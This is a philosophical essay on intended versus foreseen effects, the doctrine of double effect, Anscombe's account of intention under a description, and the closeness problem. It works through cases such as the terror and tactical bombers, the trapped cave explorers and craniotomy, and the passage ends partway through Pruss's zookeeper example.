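# Intention under a description and the closeness problem for intended and foreseen effects

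## What separates an intended effect from a foreseen one?

Most actions have effects beyond those the agent aims at. In ethics and the philosophy of action, an *intended effect* is one that the agent aims at, and a *foreseen effect*, or side effect, is one that she expects but does not aim at. Many people think that a harm the agent intends is harder to justify than an equal harm she only foresees, and this view appears in arguments about war, medicine and self-defence. The distinction is difficult to draw because a person can intend an action under one description and not under another, so a suitable redescription seems to turn an intended harm into a side effect. Philosophers call this the closeness problem because the agent then seems to intend only something very close to the harm.

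In *The Double Failure of 'Double Effect'*, Roughley describes Gill, who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. Being drunk is her end. Drinking the gin is her means, which she chooses because she believes it will get her drunk. The hangover is a side effect, since she drinks knowing it may come but it doesn't serve her purpose.

An agent intends both her ends and her means, in the strict sense of "intend" that Foot (1967) uses in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient intends the loss of the leg but may regret it deeply, so regretting an effect doesn't show that it is a side effect. Roughley points out that Gill opts for a package, drunkenness together with the risk of a hangover, though she aims only at the drunkenness.

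### The principle of double effect

Catholic moral theologians built the *principle of double effect* on this distinction. It holds that a harm intended as a means or an end is harder to justify than an equal harm that is only foreseen. The principle is usually traced to *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an article in Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century *Summa Theologica*. Aquinas argues there that a private person may repel an attacker with moderate force, even if the attacker dies, so long as he intends to save his own life and not to kill. Whether Aquinas had the modern principle in mind depends on whether he used "intend" for means as well as final ends. In *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), Mangan argues that he did.

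Mangan also gives the standard modern wording. In paraphrase, a person may do something that she foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The action in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

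If "the action in itself" in the first condition meant only the bodily movement, such as pressing a bomb release, every action would satisfy it. Roughley therefore takes the phrase to mean the action as the agent intends it, so the first condition already involves the second.

He finds a worse problem with the third condition. Suppose a pilot bombs an arms depot to shorten a war, knowing that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths, though the pilot never planned to end the war that way. The bad effect was the means to the good one. Read literally, the third condition would forbid the raid because it ended the war, but would not forbid it if it had achieved nothing. That is absurd, so the condition has to concern what the agent *takes* to be her means, which the second condition already covers. The conditions therefore depend mostly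 on what she intends.

Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that the fourth condition, proportion, can't be judged just by comparing the number of lives saved and lost. She grants that diverting a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one looks proportionate, but argues that the numbers are no longer decisive if the one is your eight-year-old daughter. Many defenders of the doctrine also require agents to try to reduce the harm they foresee, even at some sacrifice or risk to themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits this requirement to the political theorist Michael Walzer.

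The stronger of the principle's two versions, found in traditional Catholic use, comes with an absolute ban on intentionally killing an innocent person, whatever good would come of it. Moschella argues that such a ban can cover only what people intend, because every choice neglects some good. When she declines dinner with friends to work on a paper, she accepts that the friendship may suffer a little. Nobody could obey a rule that forbade all such damage without exception, but people can always refrain from aiming at damage.

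The other version has no absolute ban. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, states the core claim as a "stronger presumption" against harming innocent people when the agent intends the harm. She could still justify such an action, but she would need a stronger justification than if she had only foreseen the harm. Nelkin and Rickless, in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, likewise defend a secular version on which certain harmful acts need a stronger case, though they draw the line between the two kinds of act somewhat differently. A mistake about what the agent intended matters more on the absolute version, where it can lead us to judge a forbidden act permissible, than on the weaker version, where it changes how much justification we think she owes.

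### The two bombers

Philosophers usually test the principle on two wartime cases. The *terror bomber* kills civilians to demoralise the enemy. The *tactical bomber* destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will also kill civilians. In Bennett's *Morality and Consequences*, each bomber expects, with equal confidence, to kill ten thousand people.

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, makes the tactical bomber's raid and the terror bomber's even more alike, with no visible difference between them. Both pilots fight in a just war, make the same movements and bomb the same military facility, which stands next to a children's hospital. In both cases the two buildings are destroyed and the war is won. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility. The terror bomber wants to kill the children to frighten their government into surrendering, and he hits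 the facility only because that is the best way to make an explosion big enough to demolish the hospital.

Foot compares a judge who has an innocent man executed to appease rioters with the driver of a runaway tram who steers away from five men and towards one. The man on the track might find a foothold and survive, and the driver would not then climb down and kill him. The judge needs his victim dead, so if the hanging fails he must find another way. In ordinary life, an intended death is often more likely than a merely foreseen one, and that alone could explain why people judge it more harshly. Making the deaths equally certain removes this explanation and leaves only the intention.

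Most people judge that the terror bomber acts wrongly and that the tactical bomber may act permissibly. Philosophers agree much less that intention is the reason. McMahan wrote in 2009 that the principle had probably become a minority view among moral philosophers. In one influential objection, which he takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, a pilot asks in advance whether he may drop his bombs. It would be very odd to reply that it depends on what intention he finds when he examines his own mind. McMahan answers that a conscientious pilot normally settles what he may do before he forms the intention, so he does not yet have one to examine. A pilot who already means to kill the children can still learn from the reply that he may not bomb for that reason.

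The second standard pair comes from medicine. One doctor injects a large dose of morphine to relieve a dying patient's pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death. Another injects the same dose to cause death and so end the suffering. The pair is misleading as a description of palliative care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists agree that opioids, used appropriately, rarely depress breathing, and the belief that they hasten death may lead doctors to undertreat pain. The pair is still useful as a thought experiment if we stipulate that the dose is lethal.

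### Two misreadings

Serious defenders of the principle accept that causing harm can be wrong even when the agent only foresaw it. Foot recalls an actual case in which merchants sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. She compares them with unemployed gravediggers who pass on the same oil to get orders for graves. The gravediggers intend the deaths, while the merchants could say that nobody's death was part of their plan. Both are murderers, and a supporter of the principle can call them equally wicked, because earning a living justifies neither intending those deaths nor knowingly causing them. Likewise, a doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not justify it by saying that he intended only to relieve the pain. A foreseen harm must be proportionate to the good sought, and most versions of the principle also require the agent to have looked for a less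 harmful way to achieve it.

The other misreading confuses the distinction between intending and foreseeing with the distinction between causing and allowing. The traditional wording encourages this, since the fourth condition speaks of "permitting" the bad effect. But the tactical bomber kills the civilians, just as the terror bomber kills his victims. He does not merely allow them to die. It is also possible to allow a death and intend it. Foot imagines someone who is about to feed a beggar and then holds back because medical researchers need bodies. Doctors who divide a scarce drug among five patients, knowing that a sixth who needs all of it will die, also allow a death, but they do not intend it. A death can be intended or merely foreseen whether the agent causes it or allows it, and Bennett concludes that the two distinctions cut across each other.

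Foot came to think that much of the appeal of the principle of double effect comes from the contrast between doing harm and failing to give aid. On her account, the tram driver must choose between injuring five people and injuring one, so he should injure fewer, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to aid others. This explains our different verdicts on the two cases without appealing to intention. But it can't distinguish the two bombers, since both of them kill.

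### Telling what someone intends

According to the principle, terror bombing is harder to justify because the bomber intends the deaths. This explanation is worthless if people call the deaths intended only because they already find the raid objectionable. There must be a way to determine what an agent intends without relying on the moral verdict that the intention is supposed to explain.

Bennett bases his proposal on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that what people intend depends on which of their beliefs explain why they act. Both bombers believe that civilians will die, but only the terror bomber acts because of that belief. To show this difference, Bennett would ask each of them whether he would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The answer depends on what else we imagine the bomber believing.

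If we change only each bomber's belief that civilians will die, both men still fly, since the terror bomber still believes that his raid will break morale. If we also change everything he would infer from that belief, both stay at home. The tactical bomber reasons that if no civilians die, his bombs cannot have destroyed the factory either. An intermediate reading separates the two men. It changes that belief and only those further beliefs that concern what the deaths would cause. The terror bomber then expects no loss of morale and cancels. The tactical bomber still flies, because he never expected the deaths to cause the factory's destruction and so still expects to destroy it.

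This account distinguishes the two bombers without relying on moral judgments, but Bennett doubts that it supports the principle. Each bomber would go ahead if he lost only the belief that civilians would die. They would differ in what they then inferred, and Bennett cannot see why that difference should matter morally. One can accept this objection to the principle's moral claim and still accept his account of who intends what.

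Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, uses a similar Counterfactual Test. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome of her act if its absence would give her at least *some* reason to drop the act or switch to another that would produce the outcome. The reason need not be decisive, since she may have other reasons to carry on. If a state's planners learn that a strike on enemy combatants will spare the civilians nearby, and they count this as a reason to pick an equally useful target where civilians will be hurt, then they intended to harm civilians.

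Kamm thinks the test sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a bombed facility will stay in ruins only because the townspeople are too busy grieving for their dead to rebuild it. Without the deaths the raid would be pointless and the planners would call it off, so by the test they intend the deaths. In her view they need not, because bombing *because* people will die is different from bombing *in order that* people die. To tell the two apart, she asks what the planners would do if the facility fell but the civilians survived. If they would not kill the civilians even when they had an easy, safe and undetectable way to do it, they did not aim at the deaths.

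Her correction, like the original test, relies on the agent's reasons and on what the agent would do, so it meets the demand for independence. But both tests require an outcome to be named first. Bennett and Kamm both ask about the civilians' deaths or injuries, and the answer might change if they asked about a slightly different effect of the raid. The principle therefore also needs a way of choosing the description that does not depend on the moral verdict.

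## How can one action be intentional under one description and not under another?

A man who saws a plank belonging to Smith is sawing Smith's plank. But if he doesn't know whose plank it is, he can intend to saw the plank without intending to saw Smith's plank. Anscombe (1957) used this example in *Intention*, whose account of intentional action is the starting point for most later discussion.

In *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention*, Wiseman traces Anscombe's book *Intention* to a public quarrel in 1956, when Anscombe opposed Oxford University's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By Anscombe's scornful account, one of Truman's defenders protested that nobody can hold a man responsible just because his signature is at the foot of an order. But by signing that piece of paper, Truman ordered the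 killing of a very large number of people. Wiseman argues that Anscombe wrote *Intention* because moral philosophers had forgotten how to answer the question "What is he doing?"

### The question "Why?"

Anscombe defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which the answer, if there is one, gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social because it starts from a question other people can ask the agent rather than from her mental states.

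Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this use of "Why?" from two others. If I tell you that the cafeteria has french fries today and you ask why, you may want my evidence, such as the sign outside. If the lights go out and you ask why, you want a cause, such as a blown fuse. If a man walks out of a lecture and you ask why, you want his reason, perhaps that he needed more coffee. Only this last use tests whether someone acted intentionally.

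So far the definition is close to circular, because Anscombe has to mention reasons for acting to explain which "Why?" she means, and has to mention this "Why?" to explain what a reason for acting is. She also can't separate reasons from causes by when they occur. In a passage in University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, one person knocks a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and it made him jump. Another kills a man because the man killed his father. Both explanations mention something in the past, but only the second gives a reason for acting.

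She therefore approaches the matter from the other side and collects the replies that reject the question. Holton, in *Anscombe II*, sets them out in order:

- The agent did not know he was doing it. Someone asks why he is making that noise, and he had no idea that he was making one.
- He knew, but only by observing it, as he might know about the movements of his own gut.
- He knew without observation that his body moved, but not what made it move. Anscombe's example is the jerk people sometimes give as they drop off to sleep.

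A man who leaps back when a crocodile snaps at him is harder to classify. He knows without observation both that he jumped and what made him jump, so he can answer the question, but he answers with a cause. Anscombe calls this a mental cause and excludes it too, though she concedes that reasons and causes are not always sharply distinct. When the answer concerns the past, one mark of a reason is that it involves ideas of good or harm, as when a son avenges his father.

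Someone who replies "I was just doodling" or "for no particular reason" has not rejected the question "Why?" Anscombe compares this to replying "None" when asked how much money one has in one's pocket, which is a perfectly good answer.

### Knowing without observation

Two of these replies depend on the idea of knowing something without observing it. Anscombe introduces this idea with the example of the position of our limbs. I usually know that my knee is bent without working it out from a tingle or any other sensation that I could describe separately. Holton doubts that this is as clear as it looks, because many people treat awareness of one's own body as a form of perception, which would make it a kind of observation.

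An example from Speaks makes the contrast she needs easier to see. A patient in physical therapy watches in a mirror while a machine moves her arm in circles. She knows that her arm is going round, but only because she can see it, and she isn't moving it intentionally. If she were moving it herself, she would not need the mirror to know that.

Anscombe compares this kind of knowledge to a shopping list. A shopper fills his basket from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. If the basket doesn't match the detective's list, the detective corrects the list, but if it doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper has to change what is in the basket. An agent's knowledge of what she is doing is like the shopper's list because it guides what happens and does not merely record it.

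Anscombe's test has counterexamples. Suppose someone tries to make ten carbon copies at once and cannot tell whether he has succeeded until he checks. If he has, he made ten copies intentionally, but he did not know at the time that he was making them. Speaks considers a weaker principle from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, on which anyone who acts intentionally does at least *something* in the belief that she is doing it. The copier satisfies this principle because he knows that he is writing. But the principle doesn't identify which of the things he does are intentional, as Anscombe wanted her test to do. Her test can also count something unintentional as intentional. A person who falls over from dizziness may know without observation that she is falling and why, but she is not falling on purpose.

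I think these cases show that the test is not a complete definition of intentional action. But the claim about descriptions depends only on the weaker premise that a person who has no idea she is doing something is not doing it intentionally.

### Smith's plank

The man with the saw is at the same time sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making a great deal of sawdust. He may know that he is doing some of these things and not others.

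On Anscombe's account, if the man sawing doesn't notice the squeak, we could say that he knows about one part of what he is doing and not about another. We can't say this if he doesn't know that the plank is Smith's, because sawing Smith's plank is not a further thing he does besides sawing the plank in front of him. There is only one piece of sawing, which he knows about as sawing a plank but not as sawing Smith's plank. Anscombe concludes, in a passage that Carrigan (2023) reproduces in *Anscombe on the descriptions under which actions are performed*, that if a man knows he is doing X, and doing X is also doing Y, it does not follow that he knows he is doing Y.

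Suppose a man is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. If someone asks him why he is sawing Smith's plank, he can truthfully reject the question by saying "I didn't know I was doing that." The question "Why?" still applies to his action under the description "sawing a plank", since he knows he is doing that. If an action is intentional under the descriptions to which the question applies, his action is intentional as sawing a plank but not as sawing Smith's plank.

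### The man at the pump

Ignorance explains why some descriptions drop out. Anscombe's longest example concerns the ones that remain, and how they fit together.

A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison whose effects nobody notices until it is too late to cure them. Party chiefs live in the house with their families. The chiefs control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner expects that if they die, good men will take power and govern well, and he has told all this to the man at the pump.

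If asked why he is moving his arm up and down, this man can reply that he is pumping. He is pumping to replenish the house's water supply, and he is replenishing it to poison the people who live there. Anscombe labels these four descriptions A to D. Each description after A gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes, and D gives the intention behind all the others. His practical reasoning runs in the opposite order because, as Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains, an agent reasons from end to means. To poison the household he must replenish its water supply, to replenish it he must pump, and to pump he must move his arm.

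Each description depends on wider circumstances than the one before. If the pipe to the house had burst, the same movement of his arm would still be pumping, but it would not replenish anything. With the pipe intact and the source contaminated, moving his arm is all he has to do to poison the household.

If asked why he is poisoning the chiefs, the man can say that he is doing it *in order to* give the country a good government, but he can hardly say that he *is giving* it one. The Routledge Encyclopedia describes the series of questions as continuing into the future, beyond any description of what is now happening, so that the later answers state only a further intention with which he acts. The University of Notre Dame's commentary lists "saving the lives of hundreds" among the intentional descriptions of the pumping. This blurs the distinction between what he is doing and what he hopes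 to bring about, because whether he saves anyone depends on who takes over and what they do. The boundary is one of degree, since the deaths also lie in the future while he pumps, but they will follow in the ordinary course of things once the household drinks the water.

The questions end when he says what is good about the result he wants. If he answers that everyone will have a good life, it makes no sense to ask what he wants that for. Anscombe calls such an answer a desirability characterisation.

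At the other end, the series begins with the movement of his arm. As he pumps, certain muscles contract and his nerve fibres produce certain substances, but unless he is a physiologist he has probably never heard of either. Other descriptions are true of him but don't belong to the series. His arm casts a shadow on a rockery, and from one position the shadow looks like a face. The pump clicks rhythmically. He may hear the clicking and expect it to continue, but he does not pump in order to make it, or make it in order to poison anyone. If he started varying his strokes to beat out a tune for fun, he would be making the rhythm intentionally too, but the tune would still not be a step between A and D.

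### What "under a description" does not mean

Anscombe had thought that nobody could misunderstand the phrase "under a description", but her 1979 essay *Under a Description*, reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, goes through a list of misunderstandings. In a new example there, she puts a book down on a table without realising that she is putting it down on a puddle of ink.

Some readers took "the action under the description *putting the book on the table*" to name a peculiar object, distinct from the action itself. Anscombe replies that "under the description" belongs to the predicate. The subject is just the action, which is intentional-under-this-description and unintentional-under-that-one. Similarly, one person with two posts may receive one salary as mayor and another as professor. Anscombe's view is consistent with Leibniz's law, the rule that whatever is true of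 a thing is true of it however we refer to it. Socrates can likewise be taller than Theaetetus and not taller than Plato without breaking that rule.

Anscombe says that when people asked her what the action with all these descriptions is, she used to stare at them dumbly. She eventually advised answering with whichever of the descriptions you prefer. No description captures the action's real nature better than the others, so "moving his arm" is no truer of the man at the pump than "poisoning the household".

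Anscombe found other writers' talk of actions "done under a description" unintelligible, because whatever happens, happens under every description that is true of it. She did put the book in the ink, whatever she thought she was doing. "Under a description" makes sense only with words for how people know, want, intend or explain what happens. A new description therefore never changes what somebody did, but it can pick out another aspect of the action, and we can then ask whether the person intended that too.

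The account doesn't require agents to put descriptions into words either. A bird lands on a twig to peck at some seed, but the twig is smeared with bird-lime, a sticky substance that traps it. The bird wanted to land on the twig but not on the lime. Its single landing was intentional under the description "landing on the twig" and unintentional under the description "landing on the lime", although the bird has no language and no thoughts about descriptions.

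### One act or many?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson also held that one action has many descriptions, and he used the idea to explain what makes an event an action. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), he holds that every action is intentional under at least one description. Putting the book in the ink is something Anscombe does, rather than something that merely happens to her, because it is also her intentional act of putting the book down.

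Philosophers often call the shared view the Davidson-Anscombe thesis. Wiseman gives the usual formula, which is that if a person Fs by G-ing, then her act of F-ing is her act of G-ing. The executioner of Charles I killed the king by cutting off his head, and did not then have to perform a further act of killing. Anscombe denied that this was a philosophical thesis. She thought that nobody disputed it, and that any theory of how to count events had better agree with it.

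By contrast, Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) in effect recognises a separate act for each property a person exemplifies in acting. On this view, if I say "Hello" loudly, my saying "Hello" and my saying it loudly are two acts. One of his arguments is that a chess player checkmates her opponent *by* moving her queen but does not move her queen by moving her queen, so the checkmating and the moving must be different acts. Anscombe replies that the President of the United States is Commander-in-Chief by being President, and not President by being Commander-in-Chief, yet the President and the Commander-in-Chief are one man.

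She takes another of his arguments more seriously. John pulls a trigger, which causes the gun to go off, and Jim dies. If pulling the trigger *was* killing Jim, then John's killing Jim caused the gun to go off, which sounds bizarre. She explains that it sounds this way because we are applying a description before it has come true. It sounds equally strange to say that a man married his widow, though he did marry the woman who later became his widow. "The act which, as things turned out, was the killing of Jim caused the gun to go off" is clumsy, but there is nothing wrong with it.

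This also explains when the man at the pump poisons the household. He has finished his part when he stops pumping, and his act turns out to have been a killing once the people die. Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that this puts the killing before the death. Anscombe agrees that nobody can say "he has killed them" while they are alive. She compares the man to a father, who cannot be called a grandfather until he has a grandchild, though he need do nothing more himself. Davidson found the timing harder, and changed his answer to the question of whether Odysseus killed Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died.

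How we count acts doesn't affect what anyone intends. Goldman can say that the man at the pump performs an act of poisoning, which is intentional, and a separate act of making the pump click, which is not. Anscombe says that he performs one act, which is intentional under the description "poisoning" but not under the description "making the pump click". They agree that he didn't intend the clicking, so we can't determine a bomber's intentions by counting his acts.

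Anscombe and Davidson disagreed about how adverbs work. Davidson treated most adverbs as describing the event itself, so they should stay true however we refer to it. Anscombe imagined a man who buys something with cash from a judge's brother, and in doing so bribes the judge. The purchase is the bribe, but he does not bribe the judge with cash. "Intentionally" behaves in much the same way. It applies to an action under a description, such as sawing or poisoning, and may not stay true when we describe the same event with another verb.

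### What Oedipus didn't know

In the Greek legend, Oedipus meets an old man on the road, quarrels with him and strikes him dead. He does not know that the man is his father. Consider this argument:

1. Oedipus intends to strike the old man on the road.
2. The old man on the road is Oedipus's father.
3. Therefore, Oedipus intends to strike his father.

The argument is invalid, because both premises are true and the conclusion is false, but it would be valid if we changed "intends to strike" to "strikes" throughout. Philosophers say that "intends" resists substitution, meaning that replacing one term with another for the same person or thing can make a true sentence false. The conclusion is true on a looser reading, because the man Oedipus intends to strike is his father. But that reading only identifies the man and leaves out how Oedipus thinks of him, so we can't learn from it whether Oedipus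 meant to kill his father.

Substitution fails here because Oedipus lacks a piece of information. The same is true of the man with Smith's plank and the bird on the limed twig. It is tempting to conclude that description-relativity is just a matter of ignorance, and that a fully informed agent intends everything she knows she is doing. That would require a different principle:

*If a person intends that p, and knows that if p then q, she intends that q.*

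A person can intend an action without intending every effect they know it will have. Philosophers would say that intention is not closed under known consequence. The man with the saw knows that he is making sawdust, but if someone asks why he is making it, he can say that he isn't making it *for* anything and that it just comes with the sawing. Gill could say the same about her hangover. If intention were closed in this way, people would intend every effect they were certain of. The tactical bomber would then intend the civilian deaths, and the principle of double effect could not distinguish intended effects from those foreseen with certainty.

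In a variation on the pumping case, Anscombe describes a man who knows that the water will poison the household but has no interest in the plot. Asked why he is poisoning them, he says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. She holds that this is not the kind of answer that marks an action as intentional, so by her criteria he pumps intentionally but does not poison them intentionally. Like the merchants who sold poisonous oil, he is still to blame. *Intention* also allows for things that a person does voluntarily but not intentionally, and *Anscombe’s Account of Voluntary Action in Intention* (2020) treats them as a separate class.

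For the moral cases, the failure of closure matters much more than the failure of substitution. Oedipus's excuse is that he did not know who the old man was, and we could test it by telling him. If he then put down his stick, we would believe him. We can't test the indifferent pumper this way, because he already knows the relevant facts. The two bombers are in the same position as the pumper. Each knows what his bombs will do to the civilians, so only their reasons for acting can distinguish them, as they do on Bennett's account.

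Suppose Oedipus does recognise his father, and strikes him anyway because the old man is blocking the road. Asked why he is striking his father, he replies that he is striking a man who is in his way, and that the family connection has nothing to do with it. Perhaps he would have struck a stranger just as hard. Most people would still say that he struck his father intentionally, but his reply has the same form as the indifferent pumper's, which Anscombe accepted. She also went on to ask whether a man can determine what he intends just by saying what it is.

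## How does redescribing an act make its harm look unintended?

An Oedipus who knows whom he is striking and a pumper who knows about the poison can both defend themselves by saying that they expected the harm but that it had nothing to do with why they acted. This defence relies on a *strict account of intention*, on which an agent intends only those expected effects that explain why she acts, however certain she is of the others. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, says that something is one's intention if the hope of bringing it about contributes in the right way to explaining the action.

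Defenders of the principle of double effect have good reason to like this account, since it counts Gill's hangover and the civilian deaths caused by the tactical bomber as side effects. But it is equally strict about what counts as a means. McMahan describes a "narrow conception" of an intended means, which may include only what the agent believes is minimally necessary for her end. Someone's death is rarely necessary in this sense, because some lesser effect on the victim would usually serve that end just as well.

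### The man in the cave

Foot raised the difficulty in 1967 with a story about cave explorers. They let a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave, trapping the others behind him. Flood water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. In one version his head is inside the cave, so he will drown with the rest if they do nothing. In the other his head is outside, and rescuers will eventually free him.

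Suppose cavers trapped behind a man stuck in the cave's mouth blow him up, then say that his death was only a foreseen effect. In Foot's passage, which *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) reprints, they protest that they meant only to blow him to bits, or just "to blast him out of the cave". Foot thought that defenders of the principle of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to say where they draw the line. If anything very close to what we are literally aiming at counts as part of our aim, she asked, what is the criterion of "closeness"? The closeness problem takes its name from this question.

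The strict account supports the explorers' excuse, absurd as it sounds. They can explain why they put the charge where they did, and why they used that much dynamite, by citing the blocked exit and the rising water, without mentioning the man's death. As Chyrowicz (2023) points out in *Niebezpieczne związki* ("Dangerous Connections"), they would have taken another way out if they had found one, and they would have called for help if he had somehow survived the blast. The tests that Bennett and Kamm use give the same result, because the explorers would still light the fuse if they believed the man would survive, and they would not kill him afterwards if he did.

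As an argument about the pot-holers, the closeness problem runs as follows:

1. An agent intends an expected effect only if that effect helps explain why she acts.
2. The explorers light the fuse because the blast will clear the man's body from the exit. The fact that it will kill him does not help explain why they light it.
3. So the explorers do not intend his death.
4. The principle of double effect makes a harm harder to justify only if the agent intends it.
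5. So the principle does not make this killing harder to justify than one that is merely foreseen.
6. But this is the kind of killing that the principle is supposed to make harder to justify.
7. So the principle, combined with the strict account, fails in a case it is supposed to cover.

Even after step 5, the explorers need a proportionate reason to use the dynamite. They have one if several people will otherwise drown, especially if the man will drown too. On the absolute version of the principle, the killing was then forbidden only because the man's death was intended, and the redescription removes that objection.

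Some defenders of the principle add a closeness criterion, a rule stating when a harm is so tightly bound to the intended means that it counts as intended too. Others deny premise 2. Quinn's *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989) rewrites the principle so that premise 4 is no longer true. Defenders can also reject premise 6. According to Chyrowicz, Foot herself thought that the explorers should act, and objected only to the reasoning that defenders of the principle use to sort such cases.

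### Craniotomy

Doctors once faced a real case with the same structure. If a child's head was too large for the birth canal, delivery could be impossible, and the mother would die. In a craniotomy, the doctor crushed the child's skull and removed the body to save the mother. Chyrowicz notes that ultrasound and caesarean section have practically eliminated the operation. Catholic moralists traditionally forbade craniotomy but allowed a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, although the child would die then too. They held that the surgeon intends the child's death in the craniotomy but only foresees it in the hysterectomy.

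The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected this explanation. He argued that, strictly speaking, crushing the skull saves the mother, rather than the child's death. *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* (Delaney, 2006) summarises Hart's view of the operation as a neutral alteration of the skull, with the child's death as a foreseen effect. Hart seems to be right on the strict account, because the doctor would have achieved everything he wanted if the child had somehow survived.

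Chyrowicz reports a two-part reply by Foot. If the crushing and the death are one event, we can't call that event both wanted and unwanted just by changing its description. If they are two events, they are too close for the doctor to intend one and merely foresee the other. The first part is weak, since the bird's single landing was intentional as a landing on the twig and unintentional as a landing on the lime. The second part may be true, but it leaves open how close two events must be before someone can't intend one and merely foresee the other.

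The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar pair of operations, an abortion to save a woman's life and a hysterectomy. It argues that it is hard to see why the fetus's death isn't a regretted side effect in both, or else a regretted part of the means in both.

### People who need only seem dead

Bennett used the same reasoning on the terror bomber, who was supposed to be the clearest example of someone who intends to kill. To demoralise the enemy, Bennett says, this bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be "inoperative" only for long enough to make people believe they are dead, and he needs that belief to last until the war ends. His plan would still have worked if his victims had come back to life the day after the surrender. Bennett grants that the bomber knows they will really die and has no hope of making their bodies inoperative for that long without killing them, but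 he argues that the bomber's means include only the inoperative bodies, not the deaths.

In McMahan's version, the civilians survive by hiding in deep shelters until the war is over, so no one has to be brought back to life. Their government believes they are dead and surrenders, so the terror bomber gets everything he wanted.

If Bennett is right, the terror bomber is in much the same position as the tactical bomber, because both expect ten thousand deaths and neither needs those deaths for his plan to work.

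Real military plans can also leave out the deaths they will cause. Chyrowicz mentions a 1941 order to Royal Air Force crews, which the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci uses to make Bennett's scenario more believable. According to the order, the ultimate aim of attacking an urban area was to break the population's morale. To do this, the crews had to empty the town and make people feel constantly in danger. The order contained no mention of killing anyone, though carrying it out was bound to kill a great many people.

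Delaney replies that Bennett has left out a step. The terror bomber may need only a convincing scene of slaughter to demoralise the enemy, but he has to produce that scene somehow. He makes people look dead by killing them, not by using holograms or mind-altering drugs. Killing them is therefore a means to his means, so he intends it. Pruss gives the same reply, and adds that it would fail only if the bomber wrongly believed he was dropping a knockout gas.

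Delaney's description of what the terror bomber does is natural, but it assumes that the deaths produce the appearance of death. Bennett treats the bodies' lying still for a few months as one part of the civilians' being dead, and their never getting up again as another. The blast brings about both parts together, and the bomber needs only the first. Delaney is right if the victims lie still *because* they are dead, but if their lying still is part of being dead, killing them is not a separate step towards it.

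McMahan instead objects that the reply would also condemn killings that many defenders of the principle allow. Suppose a woman's only defence against a potentially lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at the attacker from close range. Followers of Aquinas say she can intend only to stop him, even though she knows he will die. But if the terror bomber intends the deaths because killing people is how he makes them look dead, she seems to intend a death because killing her attacker is how she stops him. McMahan finds it plausible that she need not intend his death, so he doubts the reply works against the bomber. She might answer that the burns stop the attacker before they kill him, but Bennett's bomber can say something similar about the blast.

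Even if Delaney's reply works against Bennett, it doesn't help with the cave or the craniotomy. Delaney thinks Fischer and colleagues are wrong to treat the problem about seeming deaths as parallel to these two cases. In the cave, the dynamite blows the man's body apart, which both clears the exit and kills him, so the explorers don't get him out of the exit *by* killing him. Likewise, the doctor doesn't make the child's head smaller by killing the child.

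### Deaths that do no work

The philosopher Mark Johnston built a bombing case with this feature in his comments on Delaney's doctoral dissertation. An evil enemy is hiding in an impregnable fortress and can see the outside world only through video screens, which show whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. The enemy will surrender if the screens show such explosions. The other side therefore detonates nuclear weapons over some fairly small civilian targets, and the enemy surrenders.

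Most people would call this a particularly bad case of terror bombing, though the detonations would have produced the same picture on the screens if everybody had left the area the night before. Unlike Bennett's bomber, these bombers don't need anyone to look dead, because the enemy can't see any bodies. Delaney accepts that the deaths play no causal role in the surrender.

Johnston's case closely resembles one that Quinn credits to David Lewis, in which the explosion convinces the enemy before anyone dies, so the deaths play no part in convincing them.

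Gilbert Harman suggested to Delaney a rule to cover these cases, though Delaney has no reason to think Harman accepted it. If an agent does something to make people *appear* dead, and foresees that it will also kill them, the rule counts her as intending their deaths for the purposes of double effect. The rule gives the right verdict, but Delaney rejects it. We had a concept of intending something as a means before anyone thought of the principle of double effect, and the principle is a hypothesis about that concept's moral importance. If the principle gives the wrong answer about a case, we can't save it by changing what "intend" means. Delaney calls a related mistake "backsolving", which is deciding first which acts are permissible and then sorting their effects into intended and foreseen to match.

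Pruss's case avoids the causal reply in another way. A truthful magnate promises to give billions to famine relief, which would save a million lives, if you follow his instructions exactly. You must buy a gun, sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper, so you shoot him.

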